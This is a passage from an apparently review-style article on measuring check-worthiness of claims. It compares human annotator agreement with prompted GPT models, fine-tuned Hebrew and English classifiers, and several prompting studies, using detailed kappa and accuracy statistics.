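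The annotators were also very different. The NewsClaims figure comes from crowd workers who spent about 30 seconds on a sentence, and the WorthIt figure comes from two researchers who helped write the rules they followed. The 0.58 among the Hebrew linguists therefore can't be called better or worse than the English figures, but it is a fair benchmark for models that label the same Hebrew sentences with the same labels.

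### Is disagreement noise or information?

Most of these researchers treat disagreement as noise and remove it, often by majority vote. For the Turkish tweets in CheckThat!, annotators discussed their disagreements and discarded any tweet on which they still differed. *MM-Claims* counts a post as a claim that is not check-worthy if three annotators gave it three different labels, because two of them saw a claim but only one thought it worth checking.

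There are good reasons to do this, since some disagreements are mistakes and a fact-checking team must eventually decide whether to take up a claim. Ni and colleagues go further and would drop the question that causes the disagreements. They add that check-worthiness labels become outdated, since a model trained on what mattered in the past may miss what becomes controversial later.

Daffara and colleagues take the other position, known as human label variation. They see check-worthiness as partly subjective, so two people can follow the same guidelines, give different labels and both be right. They therefore published each annotator's ratings on the full five-point scale. A majority vote would have hidden that one annotator had a lower threshold for calling a claim check-worthy, which a fact-checking team might want to know when deciding how many claims it can handle.

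Both approaches have drawbacks. Discarding disputed tweets leaves a test set of only the cases people agree on, which makes the task look better defined than it is. Keeping every label doesn't show whether a difference is a legitimate interpretation or the result of a vague rule. The two WorthIt annotators decided for themselves which of their disagreements were slips, with no third annotator to suggest which reading was unusual. Daffara and colleagues also went back to a single label for their model experiments.

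The choice affects how a model's score should be read. If the stricter WorthIt annotator, who helped to write the guidelines, were scored as a model against the other annotator's labels, 317 of the 2,160 posts would be marked wrong, an accuracy of 85 per cent. Goldin and colleagues' two measures reflect different sides of this debate, since their kappa gives a model some credit for agreeing with an outvoted linguist and their accuracy figure gives none.

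## GPT-4 and GPT-4o against three trained annotators, prompt by prompt

Goldin and colleagues wanted a check-worthiness label for every sentence in *The Knesset Corpus* (2024), which contains more than 30 million sentences from plenary sessions and committee meetings of Israel's parliament between 1998 and 2022. Because that was far more than people could label, linguists labeled a sample by hand and the researchers tested whether GPT-4 or GPT-4o could label the rest. Neither model was good enough, so the researchers trained a small Hebrew model on the linguists' labels and used that instead.

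### The sentences and the linguists

The sample has 4,987 sentences, balanced by year and by the speaker's gender, political affiliation and native language, among other factors. Besides check-worthiness, the linguists recorded each claim's type, how certain the speaker sounded, who carried out the action, and any hedges, quantities, names and dates. They could not see who had spoken or when, because the researchers added those details afterwards to keep them from influencing the labels.

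Most sentences were labelled by only one linguist, but all three labelled a set of 100, which the researchers used to measure agreement. On 35 of these, the linguists disagreed about how many claims the sentence contained or which parts of it were claims. The researchers set those sentences aside because they had no common set of claims to compare. Nine of the remaining 65 contained more than one claim. The researchers tested GPT-4 and GPT-4o on the other 56, which each contained a single claim.

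Sentences are probably harder to label when trained people cannot agree on what the sentences claim. Dropping such sentences probably raised both the linguists' agreement and the models' scores, so both may be lower on ordinary parliamentary speech.

### How often the linguists agreed

All three linguists gave the same check-worthiness label to 33 of the 56 sentences, and two of the three agreed on the other 23, so every sentence had a majority label. For only 20 sentences, all three also agreed on the type of claim, who asserted it and how firmly.

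The linguists' kappa of 0.58 is an average over the three pairs. Each linguist's average with the other two lay between 0.5 and 0.63, which Goldin and colleagues take as a sign of a consistent process. But the pairs must have differed more than those averages did. If the lowest average was 0.50, the highest 0.63 and the overall figure 0.58, one pair agreed at about 0.74 and the other two at about 0.5. One linguist may therefore have applied the labels a little differently from the other two, although a gap of that size could be partly luck with so few sentences.

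The same counts give a human benchmark for good accuracy on this test. One linguist was outvoted on each of the 23 split sentences, so on average a linguist matched the majority label 86 per cent of the time. That figure is slightly high, because each linguist's own label helped to form the majority.

### The five prompts

In each request to the models, the system prompt described the task and listed the three labels. The user prompt contained the Hebrew sentence and asked again for just one of those labels. Goldin and colleagues varied the system prompt between experiments but changed the user prompt only to translate it.

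The zero-shot system prompt held little more than the phrase "a helpful assistant that strictly classifies sentences" and the names of the labels.

For the next two experiments, the researchers translated the zero-shot prompt into Hebrew because earlier work by others had suggested that changing a prompt's language can help. One version kept the labels in English, and the other had them in Hebrew too.

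The instruction prompt, also in English, added the definitions and invented examples described earlier. The few-shot prompt kept the definitions but replaced the invented examples with the twelve labelled Knesset sentences. The examples of "not a factual proposition" are mostly easy, such as "Thank you." Some of the others do not fit the definitions printed next to them. Widely accepted facts and opinions are supposed to be "not worth checking", but the examples of "worth checking" include a remark that the State of Israel is now 66 years old and the opinion that a budget is the best way for a government to express its vision.

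The linguists' other published labels show a similar mismatch with the definitions in the prompt. They labelled a minister's remark beginning "I think it is indeed correct and proper" as not factual, but under those definitions it would be an opinion and therefore "not worth checking". A model that followed the definitions would sometimes have contradicted the linguists. The real examples in the prompt gave it some evidence of how the linguists used the labels, but the definitions conflicted with that evidence.

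### The results

The table gives the number of sentences, out of 56, on which each model matched the majority label, along with accuracy and the average kappa with the three linguists.

| Prompt | GPT-4: matches | GPT-4: accuracy | GPT-4: kappa | GPT-4o: matches | GPT-4o: accuracy | GPT-4o: kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 17 | 30.4% | 0.09 | 21 | 37.5% | 0.16 |
| Hebrew prompt, English labels | 20 | 35.7% | 0.14 | 21 | 37.5% | 0.13 |
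| Hebrew prompt, Hebrew labels | 16 | 28.6% | 0.06 | 21 | 37.5% | 0.12 |
| Instruction | 18 | 32.1% | 0.10 | 27 | 48.2% | 0.28 |
| Few-shot | 34 | 60.7% | 0.25 | 33 | 58.9% | 0.25 |

Picking one of the three labels at random would match the majority on about 19 sentences. With the first four prompts, GPT-4 matched it on between 16 and 20, so its accuracy was no better than random guessing, although its kappa was slightly above zero.

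Translating the prompt made little difference, as Goldin and colleagues conclude. GPT-4 matched three more sentences with English labels and one fewer with Hebrew labels. GPT-4o matched 21 in every case, though its kappa fell slightly.

Adding definitions to the prompt gave GPT-4o six more matches and a kappa of 0.28, the highest in the table, but gave GPT-4 only one more match. When labelled examples were added, GPT-4 went from 18 matches to 34 and overtook GPT-4o, which gained six matches but lost a little kappa. The researchers report no significant change with other numbers of examples, but they do not give those results.

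The best figures are probably slightly too high. The researchers tried all the prompts on the same 56 sentences, so the best-scoring prompt may have scored higher partly because it happened to suit those sentences. Testing it on new sentences would have removed that advantage.

### Fine-tuned Hebrew models

After the GPT experiments, Goldin and colleagues tried fine-tuned classifiers, starting with three Hebrew BERT-type models, which are much smaller than GPT-4 and suited to classifying text rather than writing it. They left out the 100 sentences that all three linguists had labelled and split the rest into about 3,900 for training, a tenth for tuning and 488 for testing.

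A classifier gives one label per sentence, but some sentences contain several claims. The researchers labelled such a sentence "worth checking" if any of its claims was worth checking. Otherwise, they labelled it "not a factual proposition" if any claim had that label, and "not worth checking" if none did.

| Classifier | Accuracy, 56 sentences | Kappa, 56 sentences | Accuracy, 488 sentences | Kappa, 488 sentences |
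|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlephBertGimmel | 76.8% | 0.61 | 74.6% | 0.59 |
| DictaBERT | 76.8% | 0.62 | 75.5% | 0.60 |
| Knesset-DictaBERT | 78.6% | 0.63 | 77.3% | 0.63 |

Knesset-DictaBERT matched the majority label on 44 of the 56 sentences, ten more than the best GPT result, and the researchers chose it to label the whole corpus.

The comparison was uneven because the classifiers learned from thousands of sentences labelled by the same linguists, while the GPT models saw at most twelve. From that many examples, a classifier can learn labelling habits that the written definitions omit or even contradict. Goldin and colleagues did not fine-tune GPT-4o, so their results do not show which model would do better with the same training. That test will soon be difficult to run, because OpenAI stopped accepting new fine-tuning customers in May 2026 and existing customers will be unable to start new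 training jobs from 6 January 2027.

Knesset-DictaBERT had another advantage, because its training text probably included most of the 56 test sentences, though without their labels. Goldin and Wintner (2024), in *Knesset-DictaBERT*, started with DictaBERT, a general Hebrew model, and trained it on 80 per cent of the corpus of Knesset debates. They hid 15 per cent of the word pieces and trained the model to predict them, which raised its success rate from 48.0 to 52.6 per cent. This extra training does not seem to have mattered much, because the ordinary DictaBERT did almost as well, with 43 matches against 44. The labelled sentences probably put the classifiers ahead.

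The kappas of the classifiers and the GPT models are not directly comparable either. On the 56 sentences, the researchers scored the classifiers against the majority label and the GPT models against each linguist separately. A majority label tends to be easier to match because it excludes one linguist's slip or unusual reading. Against the majority label, the few-shot GPT models would probably have had a kappa between 0.25 and 0.41, depending on how often they used each label. That would be closer to 0.63 but still below it.

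For the same reason, Knesset-DictaBERT's kappa of 0.63 against the majority does not show that it is better than the linguists, whose kappa with one another was 0.58. Its accuracy was 79 per cent, below the average linguist's 86 per cent. On the 488 sentences, the reference is one linguist's label, so the kappa of 0.63 there is more comparable to the agreement between two linguists, but it comes from different sentences.

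### Why GPT-4o's accuracy rose while its kappa fell

GPT-4o's accuracy rose but its kappa fell when its prompt included labelled examples. The likely reason is higher chance agreement, as with the invented Model B.

Goldin and colleagues do not report how often the linguists or the models used each label, but it is possible to estimate chance agreement from their results. Rearranging the kappa formula gives

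p_e = (p_o − kappa) / (1 − kappa)

GPT-4o's chance-corrected agreement is (0.482 − 0.28)/0.72 = 0.28 with the instruction prompt and (0.589 − 0.25)/0.75 = 0.45 with the few-shot prompt. Accuracy rose by 11 percentage points and chance agreement by 17, so the examples probably led GPT-4o to choose the linguists' most common label more often.

The calculation is approximate, because it combines an accuracy measured against the majority label with a kappa measured against individual linguists. To correct for this roughly, we can assume that GPT-4o did equally well on the unanimous and the split sentences, and that it chose the outvoted linguist's label on half of the split sentences where it missed the majority. It would then have agreed with an individual linguist on about 45 per cent of sentences with the instruction prompt and 54 per cent with the few-shot prompt, and chance agreement would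 be about 24 and 38 per cent. These values are lower than the uncorrected ones, but chance agreement still rises more than actual agreement.

The classifiers' results can be compared without this correction, because their accuracy and kappa on the 56 sentences both use the majority label. Their chance agreement works out at 0.39 to 0.42, similar to the estimate of 0.38 to 0.45 for GPT-4o with the few-shot prompt. One explanation is that GPT-4o used the three labels about as often as the linguists did when given examples, but used the most common label too rarely when given only definitions. It would then match more sentences because its mix of labels was right, without getting any better at judging which label fit each sentence.

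The examples seem to have helped GPT-4 more. Its accuracy nearly doubled, and its kappa rose from 0.10 to 0.25 even though its estimated chance agreement also rose, from 0.25 to 0.48.

The classifiers' results also set a minimum for the share of the most common label. Chance agreement is a weighted average of the three labels' shares in the reference, so it cannot exceed the largest share. For Knesset-DictaBERT it was about 0.42, so at least 24 of the 56 sentences had the same majority label. A program that gave this label to every sentence would have matched at least 24. Seven of the ten GPT results are lower than that, and only GPT-4o with definitions and both models with examples are higher. The label's true share may be nearer half, in which case GPT-4o with definitions would have done no better than the program.

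A model can score below such a program by favouring a label that the linguists seldom use. Ocampo and colleagues saw a model favour one label in this way when they applied the ClaimBuster labels to claims from an extremist forum. Given no examples in its prompt, the smallest Llama model they tested labelled nearly every claim in hateful messages non-factual. It matched a human expert on 99 per cent of the non-factual claims but only 3 per cent of the check-worthy ones. Its overall accuracy on those messages was 29 per cent, about the same as GPT-4's in the zero-shot test. GPT-4 may have favoured a different label, or the same one less strongly.

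Counting how often the linguists and the models used each label would settle these questions. Goldin and colleagues have published the annotated sentences, so anyone can count the linguists' labels. Counting the models' labels requires their outputs, and anyone who has to generate those again won't know which dated versions to use, because Goldin and colleagues identify the models only as GPT-4 and GPT-4o.

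### What 56 sentences can settle

The two best accuracies in the GPT table, 60.7 and 58.9 per cent, differ by one sentence out of 56, which is much less than the uncertainty around each. The 95 per cent interval for GPT-4's 34 matches runs from about 48 to 72 per cent, so its true accuracy on sentences like these could be anywhere from close to a coin toss to nearly three in four.

Kappa is even less certain. For one model and one linguist, a kappa near 0.25 has a margin of roughly 0.23 either way, so it could be anywhere from almost no agreement beyond chance to 0.48. Averaging over three linguists narrows this range only a little, because the sentences and the model's labels are the same each time. The difference between 0.28 and 0.25 is far too small to show that examples made GPT-4o worse. The fall might not recur on other sentences, in which case the explanation above is not needed.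 The evidence is stronger that accuracy rose without a matching rise in kappa than that kappa fell.

The linguists' kappa with one another, 0.58, has a margin of about 0.18. Their range and the range for the best GPT results overlap slightly, between 0.40 and 0.48. A gap of about 0.3 is still roughly twice its standard error, so the models probably agreed with the linguists less than the linguists agreed with one another, though the size of the gap is much less certain.

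Comparisons between prompts are a little more precise than these intervals suggest, because every prompt was used on the same sentences. Each comparison depends on how many sentences were labelled correctly with one prompt and incorrectly with the other. A sign test gives the probability of a split at least as lopsided as the observed one if the two prompts were equally good.

- **GPT-4, definitions and then examples.** The examples raised its matches from 18 to 34. Even if they had spoiled all 18 of the earlier matches, a lead this large would come up by luck only about 4 times in 100. The improvement is almost certainly real.
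- **GPT-4o, definitions and then examples.** Its matches rose from 27 to 33. This passes the usual 5 per cent threshold only if the examples spoiled none of the earlier 27 matches, which is unlikely.
- **Knesset-DictaBERT and few-shot GPT-4.** The classifier led by 44 to 34. That passes the threshold only if there were no more than 20 sentences on which exactly one of the two was right. If their mistakes were unrelated, there would be about 25.

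The classifier's lead over GPT-4 on these sentences is therefore not conclusive. Knesset-DictaBERT's 77 per cent accuracy on the 488 other sentences makes that lead more believable, but the researchers did not run the GPT models on those.

Goldin and colleagues acknowledge that the test set is "unusually small" but argue that its reference labels are of high quality because three experts labelled every sentence. They also saw little point in testing harder sentences because the GPT models did so badly on single-claim sentences, which are relatively easy.

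The defence works for the decision they faced, which was whether either model could label 30 million sentences in place of the linguists. A model that misses the majority label on 22 of 56 easy sentences cannot do that. But good reference labels do not reduce the sampling error of such a small set, and the study needed more sentences to rank the prompts or measure the gap between models and people. The 488-sentence test set was already available. Its reference labels are noisier because only one linguist labelled each sentence, but using it would have cut the margins of error on accuracy to about a third.

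A larger test with the same kind of labels gives similar results. Ocampo and colleagues compared twelve open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, with one human expert on more than 1,600 claims. The best model, OLMo2-32B, matched the expert on about 59 per cent of claims, close to the few-shot GPT models, with a kappa of 0.365. Its kappa rose to 0.483 when they merged the two labels for claims that are not check-worthy. Confusing an opinion with a question would not affect a fact-checker, who mainly needs to know which sentences to look at. Goldin and colleagues do not report a two-label result, so it is unclear how many of GPT-4's and GPT-4o's errors would have affected one.

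Goldin and colleagues list other limits. So far they have predicted only the check-worthiness label in their scheme, and they have not yet shown that the scheme works in other languages or outside parliament. They also say their experiments with current large language models were limited to GPT-4o, although the results include GPT-4. The study did not test any model that reasons before it answers.

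## Guidelines, context and reasoning steps in the prompt

Goldin and colleagues tried only one set of definitions, showed the models each sentence on its own, and allowed only a label as the answer. Three other studies varied these conditions. One changed how much of the annotation guidelines the prompt contained and whether the model saw any context, another compared a long checklist with a short instruction, and the third had GPT-4 reason about each sentence in several ways. All three scored the models on a yes-or-no decision, which is easier than the three-way choice in the Hebrew test.

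### Four levels of guideline detail

Majer and Šnajder tested GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 3 8B, which stronger models have since replaced, on the five English datasets described earlier. For each dataset they turned the human annotators' guidelines into prompts of increasing length:

- **Bare question:** whether the sentence contains a check-worthy claim, yes or no, with no definition.
- **Task description:** what the task is and which labels are possible.
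- **Explanations:** what each label means, or general rules for doubtful cases, or both.
- **Examples:** the examples printed in the guidelines, on top of everything else.

They kept the original wording where they could, to test whether guidelines written for people work as prompts with little editing. They left out the additional examples, typically 20 to 30, that the annotators of ClaimBuster and of the environmental claims had received. The table gives GPT-4 Turbo's F1 score for the check-worthy label. The last row is for a BERT classifier that they fine-tuned on each dataset.

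| Prompt | ClaimBuster | CheckThat! tweets | Environmental claims | NewsClaims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare question | 0.805 | 0.467 | 0.416 | 0.583 |
| Task description | 0.885 | 0.552 | 0.773 | 0.572 |
| Explanations | 0.889 | 0.583 | 0.690 | 0.480 |
| Examples | 0.927 | 0.556 | 0.596 | 0.523 |
| Fine-tuned BERT | 0.938 | 0.472 | 0.822 | 0.771 (different test sentences) |

F1 is not corrected for chance, so these scores should be compared with a baseline. Answering "yes" every time would score about 0.40 on the environmental claims, 0.41 on the tweets and 0.67 on NewsClaims, where half of the test sentences are claims. GPT-4 Turbo always scored below this baseline on NewsClaims, and with the bare question it scored barely above it on the environmental claims.

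Adding detail to the prompt steadily improved results only on ClaimBuster. Its guidelines are short and define three labels that hardly overlap, and the longest prompt gave two plain examples of each. The test set also contained only sentences on which three experts had agreed, so the definitions and examples fitted the reference labels well.

On the environmental claims, the large gain came from the task description, which supplied the European Commission's definition of an environmental claim. The bare question asked for "a check-worthy claim" without telling the model that the claim had to be environmental. Adding the explanations then lowered the score, probably because most of them are reasons to answer "no", such as a sentence being too technical for an average consumer or not specific about an environmental impact. All three models rejected a jargon-filled sentence about the approval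 of the luxury group Kering's "SBT for a 1.5°C trajectory". The human annotators had accepted it, so a model that followed the written rule would have been marked wrong.

For the tweets, annotators had chosen among several answers, which Majer and Šnajder reduced to "yes" and "no". One of the "no" answers was for tweets too trivial for a professional to check, but its explanation began with the statement that the tweet was worth fact-checking. GPT-4 Turbo still did better with the guidelines, while GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 3 did best with the bare question. Only 39 of the test tweets were check-worthy, so the differences between GPT-4 Turbo's results with the three longer prompts could come down to a few tweets.

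The NewsClaims guidelines select claims by topic and do not mention check-worthiness. The annotators could see the surrounding article, but the models received only the sentence. Majer and Šnajder estimate that about one in ten test claims, such as "That's also false", makes little sense alone. GPT-3.5 Turbo's score fell with each addition to the prompt, from 0.531 to 0.206.

### Errors in opposite directions

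Majer and Šnajder also looked for sentences that all three models got wrong with all three of the longer prompts. They found one in ClaimBuster and 14 among the tweets, all of which the models had wrongly labelled "yes". In PoliClaim, the dataset of governors' speeches that covers only verifiability, they found 65, all wrongly labelled "no".

One of the 65 was "We are finally going to fix the darn roads." Ni and colleagues, who built PoliClaim, discuss this sentence in their paper and regard "darn" as subjective but the pledge to repair roads as verifiable. The prompt's guidelines require a sentence to present facts explicitly and with enough detail to guide a fact-checker, and the models seem to have applied this requirement more strictly than the annotators did.

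GPT-4 Turbo's F1 on PoliClaim fell from 0.844 with the bare question to 0.541 with the explanations and 0.563 with the examples, both below the 0.78 that answering "yes" every time would have scored. With the task description, the paper reports 0.679 in one table and 0.619 in another for the same set-up.

### Speaker data and surrounding sentences

Because people usually judge a sentence knowing who spoke and what came before, Majer and Šnajder added context to the prompts for ClaimBuster and PoliClaim, the two datasets that had it for every sentence. The surrounding sentences were those the human annotators could see, which were four earlier statements for ClaimBuster and one sentence on each side for PoliClaim. The speaker data included the speaker's name and party and, for ClaimBuster, a title and a rating of the statement's sentiment. The table shows GPT-4 Turbo's F1 with the longest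 prompt.

| Added context | ClaimBuster, check-worthiness | PoliClaim, verifiability |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.927 | 0.563 |
| Surrounding sentences | 0.872 | 0.727 |
| Speaker data | 0.916 | 0.592 |
| Both | 0.885 | 0.732 |

On ClaimBuster, speaker data made almost no difference to GPT-4 Turbo, while surrounding sentences made its results worse. On PoliClaim, surrounding sentences helped more than speaker data, both for GPT-4 Turbo and for Llama 3 with the longer prompts. The paper's summary that speaker data helps more than surrounding sentences therefore fits the ClaimBuster results but not these PoliClaim results.

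The datasets differ in how much the labels depended on context. ClaimBuster's annotators had to press a button to see the earlier statements and did so for only 14 per cent of sentences, so most labels rest on the sentence alone. A debate also has several speakers, and a model may confuse an opponent's claim with the sentence it has to label. PoliClaim's guidelines told annotators to consider the neighbouring sentences, which are often needed to tell what a "we" or an "it" refers to. Even so, GPT-4 Turbo scored below 0.844 with every prompt that included context, and it had reached 0.844 with the bare question.

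### Ranking claims instead of labelling them

Yes-or-no labels don't show which sentences to check first, so Majer and Šnajder also ranked the sentences by the probability the model assigned to the check-worthy answer, using the best prompt for each dataset. All ten of GPT-4 Turbo's highest-ranked ClaimBuster sentences were check-worthy, as were nine of its top ten tweets and nine of its top ten environmental sentences.

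GPT-4 Turbo labelled the tweets poorly, and its stated probabilities were off by about 35 percentage points on average. A model that is overconfident about everything can still put the best candidates at the top of a ranking, because only the order matters. The ranking of the tweets was less accurate further down the list. There were 39 check-worthy tweets, and about 62 per cent of the 39 that GPT-4 Turbo ranked highest were check-worthy. Only two of Llama 3's top ten tweets were check-worthy, so a good ranking also depends on the model.

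### The fine-tuned baseline and the suspicion of leakage

BERT scored higher than the best prompted model on every dataset except the tweets. Its lead was at most 0.05 on ClaimBuster, PoliClaim and the environmental claims, and Majer and Šnajder doubt that labelling thousands of sentences by hand is worth the effort for so small a gain. On NewsClaims the lead was larger, 0.771 against 0.670 on the same test sentences.

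They also warn that data leakage may have inflated GPT-4 Turbo's ClaimBuster score. The dataset has been public for years and many researchers use it, so its sentences and labels may have been in the models' training text. A model could then recall a label instead of working it out. Their evidence is indirect. Llama 3 roughly kept up with the GPT models on the other datasets but fell well behind on ClaimBuster. However, Llama 3 8B is also by far the smallest of the three models, so it may just have been worse at this three-label task.

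A newer test suggests that easy sentences account for part of GPT-4 Turbo's high score. Amatya, V and Setty (2026), in *Calibrating Small Language Models for Claim Check-Worthiness Detection*, gave GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 a list of criteria and six examples, then tested them on all 2,740 labelled sentences from the 2016 debates in ClaimBuster. F1 for the check-worthy label was 0.685 for GPT-5.2 and 0.631 for Claude, far below GPT-4 Turbo's 0.927 on the sentences that experts had agreed on. The 2016 labels were just as public, so leakage should have helped the newer models too. But the criteria in the prompt were not ClaimBuster's own, which may also have lowered their scores.

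Amatya and colleagues report F1 for both labels, which together with the label counts gives a kappa of about 0.59 for GPT-5.2 and 0.55 for Claude Opus 4.6. These figures measure agreement with a majority label on a two-label task, so they are not directly comparable with the 0.25 to 0.28 from the Hebrew test. A fine-tuned classifier that a fact-checking start-up was using in production scored 0.43 on the same sentences. The prompted models also did better on a set of English texts from the 2024 CheckThat! competition, so the advantage of fine-tuning in the older studies may not hold for current models.

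Amatya and colleagues also used labelled sentences outside the prompt. For each new sentence, they found the most similar sentences that people had already labelled, calculated the model's average error on those, and corrected the new score by that amount. This helped GPT-5.2 little on the debates. It helped Gemma 3 4B, a small model that had marked 66 per cent of the sentences as check-worthy when the true share was 26 per cent. Its F1, weighted by label frequency, rose from 0.568 to 0.760.

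### MultiCW: a long checklist against a short instruction

Hyben, Kula and colleagues (2026), in *MultiCW*, built a much larger test. Their dataset has 123,722 texts in 16 languages. Half are formal and half informal, and half are check-worthy. They ran 15 models on the 18,444 test texts with two prompts. With that many texts, a difference of three percentage points is far outside sampling error, whereas in the Hebrew test it would have been fewer than two sentences.

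The short prompt defines a check-worthy sentence as one with a verifiable factual claim that could be harmful, and asks for "yes" or "no". Hyben and colleagues call it zero-shot, but by the definitions used here it is an instruction prompt. The long prompt, which they call chain-of-thought, has ten steps. The model must look for claims and consider whether they are likely to be false, whether the public would care, whether they could do harm, whether the text cites sources and whether its tone is sensational. A closing rule turns the answers into a decision. The prompt also forbids any explanation, so the model could not write out the steps and the prompt is better described as a checklist.

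Because the test is balanced, accuracy converts directly into kappa. Half the reference labels are "yes" and half are "no". If a model answers "yes" for a share *m* of the texts, chance agreement is

p_e = 0.5 × m + 0.5 × (1 − m) = 0.5

whatever *m* is. Kappa is then (accuracy − 0.5)/0.5, or 2 × accuracy − 1. GPT-4o's accuracy of 0.72 with the short prompt is a kappa of 0.44.

| Model | Checklist: accuracy | Checklist: kappa | Short prompt: accuracy | Short prompt: kappa |
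|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.69 | 0.38 | 0.72 | 0.44 |
| GPT-4o Mini | 0.69 | 0.38 | 0.76 | 0.52 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.65 | 0.30 | 0.73 | 0.46 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.59 | 0.18 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.74 | 0.48 | 0.65 | 0.30 |
| Nemotron-4 340B | 0.79 | 0.58 | 0.72 | 0.44 |

Hyben and colleagues got mixed results from guiding models through intermediate steps, although they conclude that it is particularly effective. Ten models did better with the checklist and one did the same, but all four OpenAI models did worse. GPT-4o Mini, the cheaper version of GPT-4o, was the best OpenAI model in the test, and it did best with the short prompt.

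The closing rule may explain some of this. It makes a text check-worthy if any one of several answers points that way, and the lack of a credible source in the text is enough, so nearly every factual sentence without a citation would qualify. With the checklist, GPT-4.1's precision, averaged over the two labels, was 0.71 and its accuracy was 0.65. On a balanced test, such a gap arises only when a model gives one label more often than the other, and its size implies that GPT-4.1 gave the same answer to about three-quarters of the texts. The published figures do not show which answer, but the rule makes "yes" more likely. With the short prompt, GPT-4.1 used both answers about equally often. Claude 3.5 Haiku evidently did not apply the rule so strictly.

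### Labels that come from the source of a text

The best fine-tuned classifiers in *MultiCW* reached an accuracy of 0.92 (a kappa of about 0.84), well above every prompted model. Part of that lead probably comes from how Hyben and colleagues assembled the labels.

Hyben and colleagues labelled texts by their source instead of having annotators judge each one. Claims taken from fact-checking articles counted as check-worthy because a fact-checker had already chosen them. The collections contained no formal texts that were not check-worthy, so Hyben and colleagues added sentences from Wikipedia and labelled them all "not check-worthy", because they considered Wikipedia common knowledge. A Wikipedia sentence giving the number of pensioners in Israel would therefore be labelled "not check-worthy", although Goldin and colleagues use such a sentence as their example of one worth checking.

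A classifier trained on 86,000 of these texts can learn to recognise encyclopaedia sentences, which is enough to separate the labels in much of the formal half. The best classifier's accuracy was 0.97 on formal texts and 0.88 on informal ones. A prompted model cannot infer that the source determines the label.

The informal half has a similar weakness. The collections had informal texts labelled "not check-worthy" in only five of the 16 languages (Arabic, Bulgarian, English, Spanish and Turkish). For the other eleven, Hyben and colleagues machine-translated English sentences from a dataset about claims in general. XLM-R, one of the classifiers, had an accuracy between 0.80 and 0.88 in the first five languages and between 0.90 and 0.98 in the other eleven. Nemotron-4 340B, the best prompted model, was also less accurate in the five, at 0.64 to 0.76 compared with 0.79 to 0.87 elsewhere.

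Hyben and colleagues attribute such differences to the way languages express claims, but English, usually a language model's strongest language, was among the weakest here. The likelier reason is that a fact-checked post is easier to tell from a translated sentence than from another real post in the same language. If so, the accuracies above overestimate how well these models would agree with people judging text by text.

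### AFaCTA: three reasoning paths and a vote

Ni and colleagues let GPT-4 write out its reasoning, and used it to estimate which labels to trust. Their method, AFaCTA, concerns verifiability only. It puts every sentence, together with its neighbours, through three separate paths:

1. **Direct question.** GPT-4 answers "yes" or "no" to whether the sentence contains any objective information, without reasoning.
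2. **Fact extraction.** GPT-4 separates the objective from the subjective content, extracts the factual part, explains whether anyone could verify it, and assigns it to a category such as a statistic, a law or a specific pledge.
3. **Debate.** One request has GPT-4 argue that the sentence contains objective information, and another has it argue the opposite. GPT-4 then reads both arguments and picks a side.

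The model makes the final decision in the debate twice, with the arguments in opposite order, because models tend to favour an argument based on its position. With two small open models that Ni and colleagues tried, Llama 2 13B and Zephyr 7B, the two verdicts conflicted in 99 and 97 per cent of cases respectively, so the method was useless for them.

AFaCTA gives one vote each to the direct question and fact extraction, and half a vote to each of the two debate verdicts. A sentence with more than 1.5 of the three votes counts as a factual claim. If all the votes agree, AFaCTA treats the label as reliable. Otherwise, a person should check it.

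In one sentence, a governor is thankful that "we haven't suffered any loss of life" in a storm. In the fact-extraction path, GPT-4 left out the gratitude and extracted the statement that nobody had died, which a quick reader might miss. Its output added that official records could confirm the statement.

Ni and colleagues tested the method on PoliClaim's 816 sentences, all from 2022 speeches, which they chose partly because the models were unlikely to have seen them in training. The reference labels are those the two experts agreed on after discussion, without seeing GPT-4's output. In the table, GPT-4's kappa is the average of its kappas with each expert, and the experts' accuracy is calculated from the labels they first assigned independently.

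| Sentences | GPT-4: kappa | Between experts: kappa | GPT-4: accuracy | Experts: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 816 | 0.615 | 0.690 | 86.3% | 92.8% |
| All votes agree (49%) | 0.833 | 0.743 | 98.5% | 94.9% |
| Votes split (51%) | 0.418 | 0.629 | 74.6% | 90.8% |

Where the votes agreed, GPT-4 made six mistakes in about 398 sentences and was closer to the reference labels than an average expert working alone. If the reference label always followed the experts when they agreed, their accuracy implies that they had first disagreed on about 41 of these sentences. GPT-4 matched the outcome of their discussion on at least 35 of those. The experts also agreed with each other more on the 398 sentences than on the rest, so these sentences were somewhat easier for everyone.

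GPT-4 was far behind the experts on the half of the sentences where the votes split, so in practice it saves about half the labelling work. Ni and colleagues also trained classifiers on sentences that GPT-4 had labelled with full agreement, and these performed almost as well as classifiers trained on labels that people had partly checked.

In one of its six mistakes, GPT-4 found a factual claim in a request that a sheriff and some firefighters stand up to be thanked, because the request implied that they were present. In another, it missed a claim beginning "It's the result of great investment decisions", in which "it" referred to pension fund returns mentioned too far back for the prompt to include.

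The result was weaker on 140 COVID-19 tweets that the same experts relabelled. GPT-4 was 96.3 per cent accurate where its votes agreed, against 95.7 per cent for the experts, a difference of less than one tweet. GPT-3.5 was less accurate than the experts on both datasets, even where its votes agreed.

The reasoning steps did not improve the labels much. GPT-4's kappa with the experts was 0.633 with the direct question alone, slightly above the 0.615 of the combined vote, and only 0.437 with fact extraction alone. The two longer paths use roughly 6.5 and 8.5 times as many tokens as the direct question, so nearly all of AFaCTA's tokens go toward identifying which labels to trust.

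Asking GPT-4 the same question many times is a poorer way to find unreliable labels than having it argue for the opposite view. Ni and colleagues had GPT-4 answer the direct question eleven times per sentence, reasoning freely each time, at a temperature that let the wording vary. All eleven answers agreed on 58 per cent of sentences, but only 84 per cent of those labels were right. Repeated answers tend to share the same mistake, which an argument for the opposite view has some chance of exposing.

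### Which prompt effects recur

Stating clearly which claims count helped whenever the bare question left this out. GPT-4 Turbo's largest gain in these experiments came when the prompt specified that the claims had to be environmental, and GPT-4o's kappa in Hebrew was highest when the prompt defined the labels.

Adding further rules to the prompt was as likely to hurt results as to help, often because it shifted the model towards one answer. The clearest example is PoliClaim, where two studies used the same 816 sentences. With a question about "any objective information", GPT-4 labelled about 86 per cent of them correctly. With the full guidelines, the later GPT-4 Turbo missed so many claims that it scored below a program that always answers "yes". Both studies used Ni and colleagues' definition, but the strict wording of the guidelines raised the model's threshold for answering "yes". The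 closing rule of the *MultiCW* checklist probably lowered that threshold.

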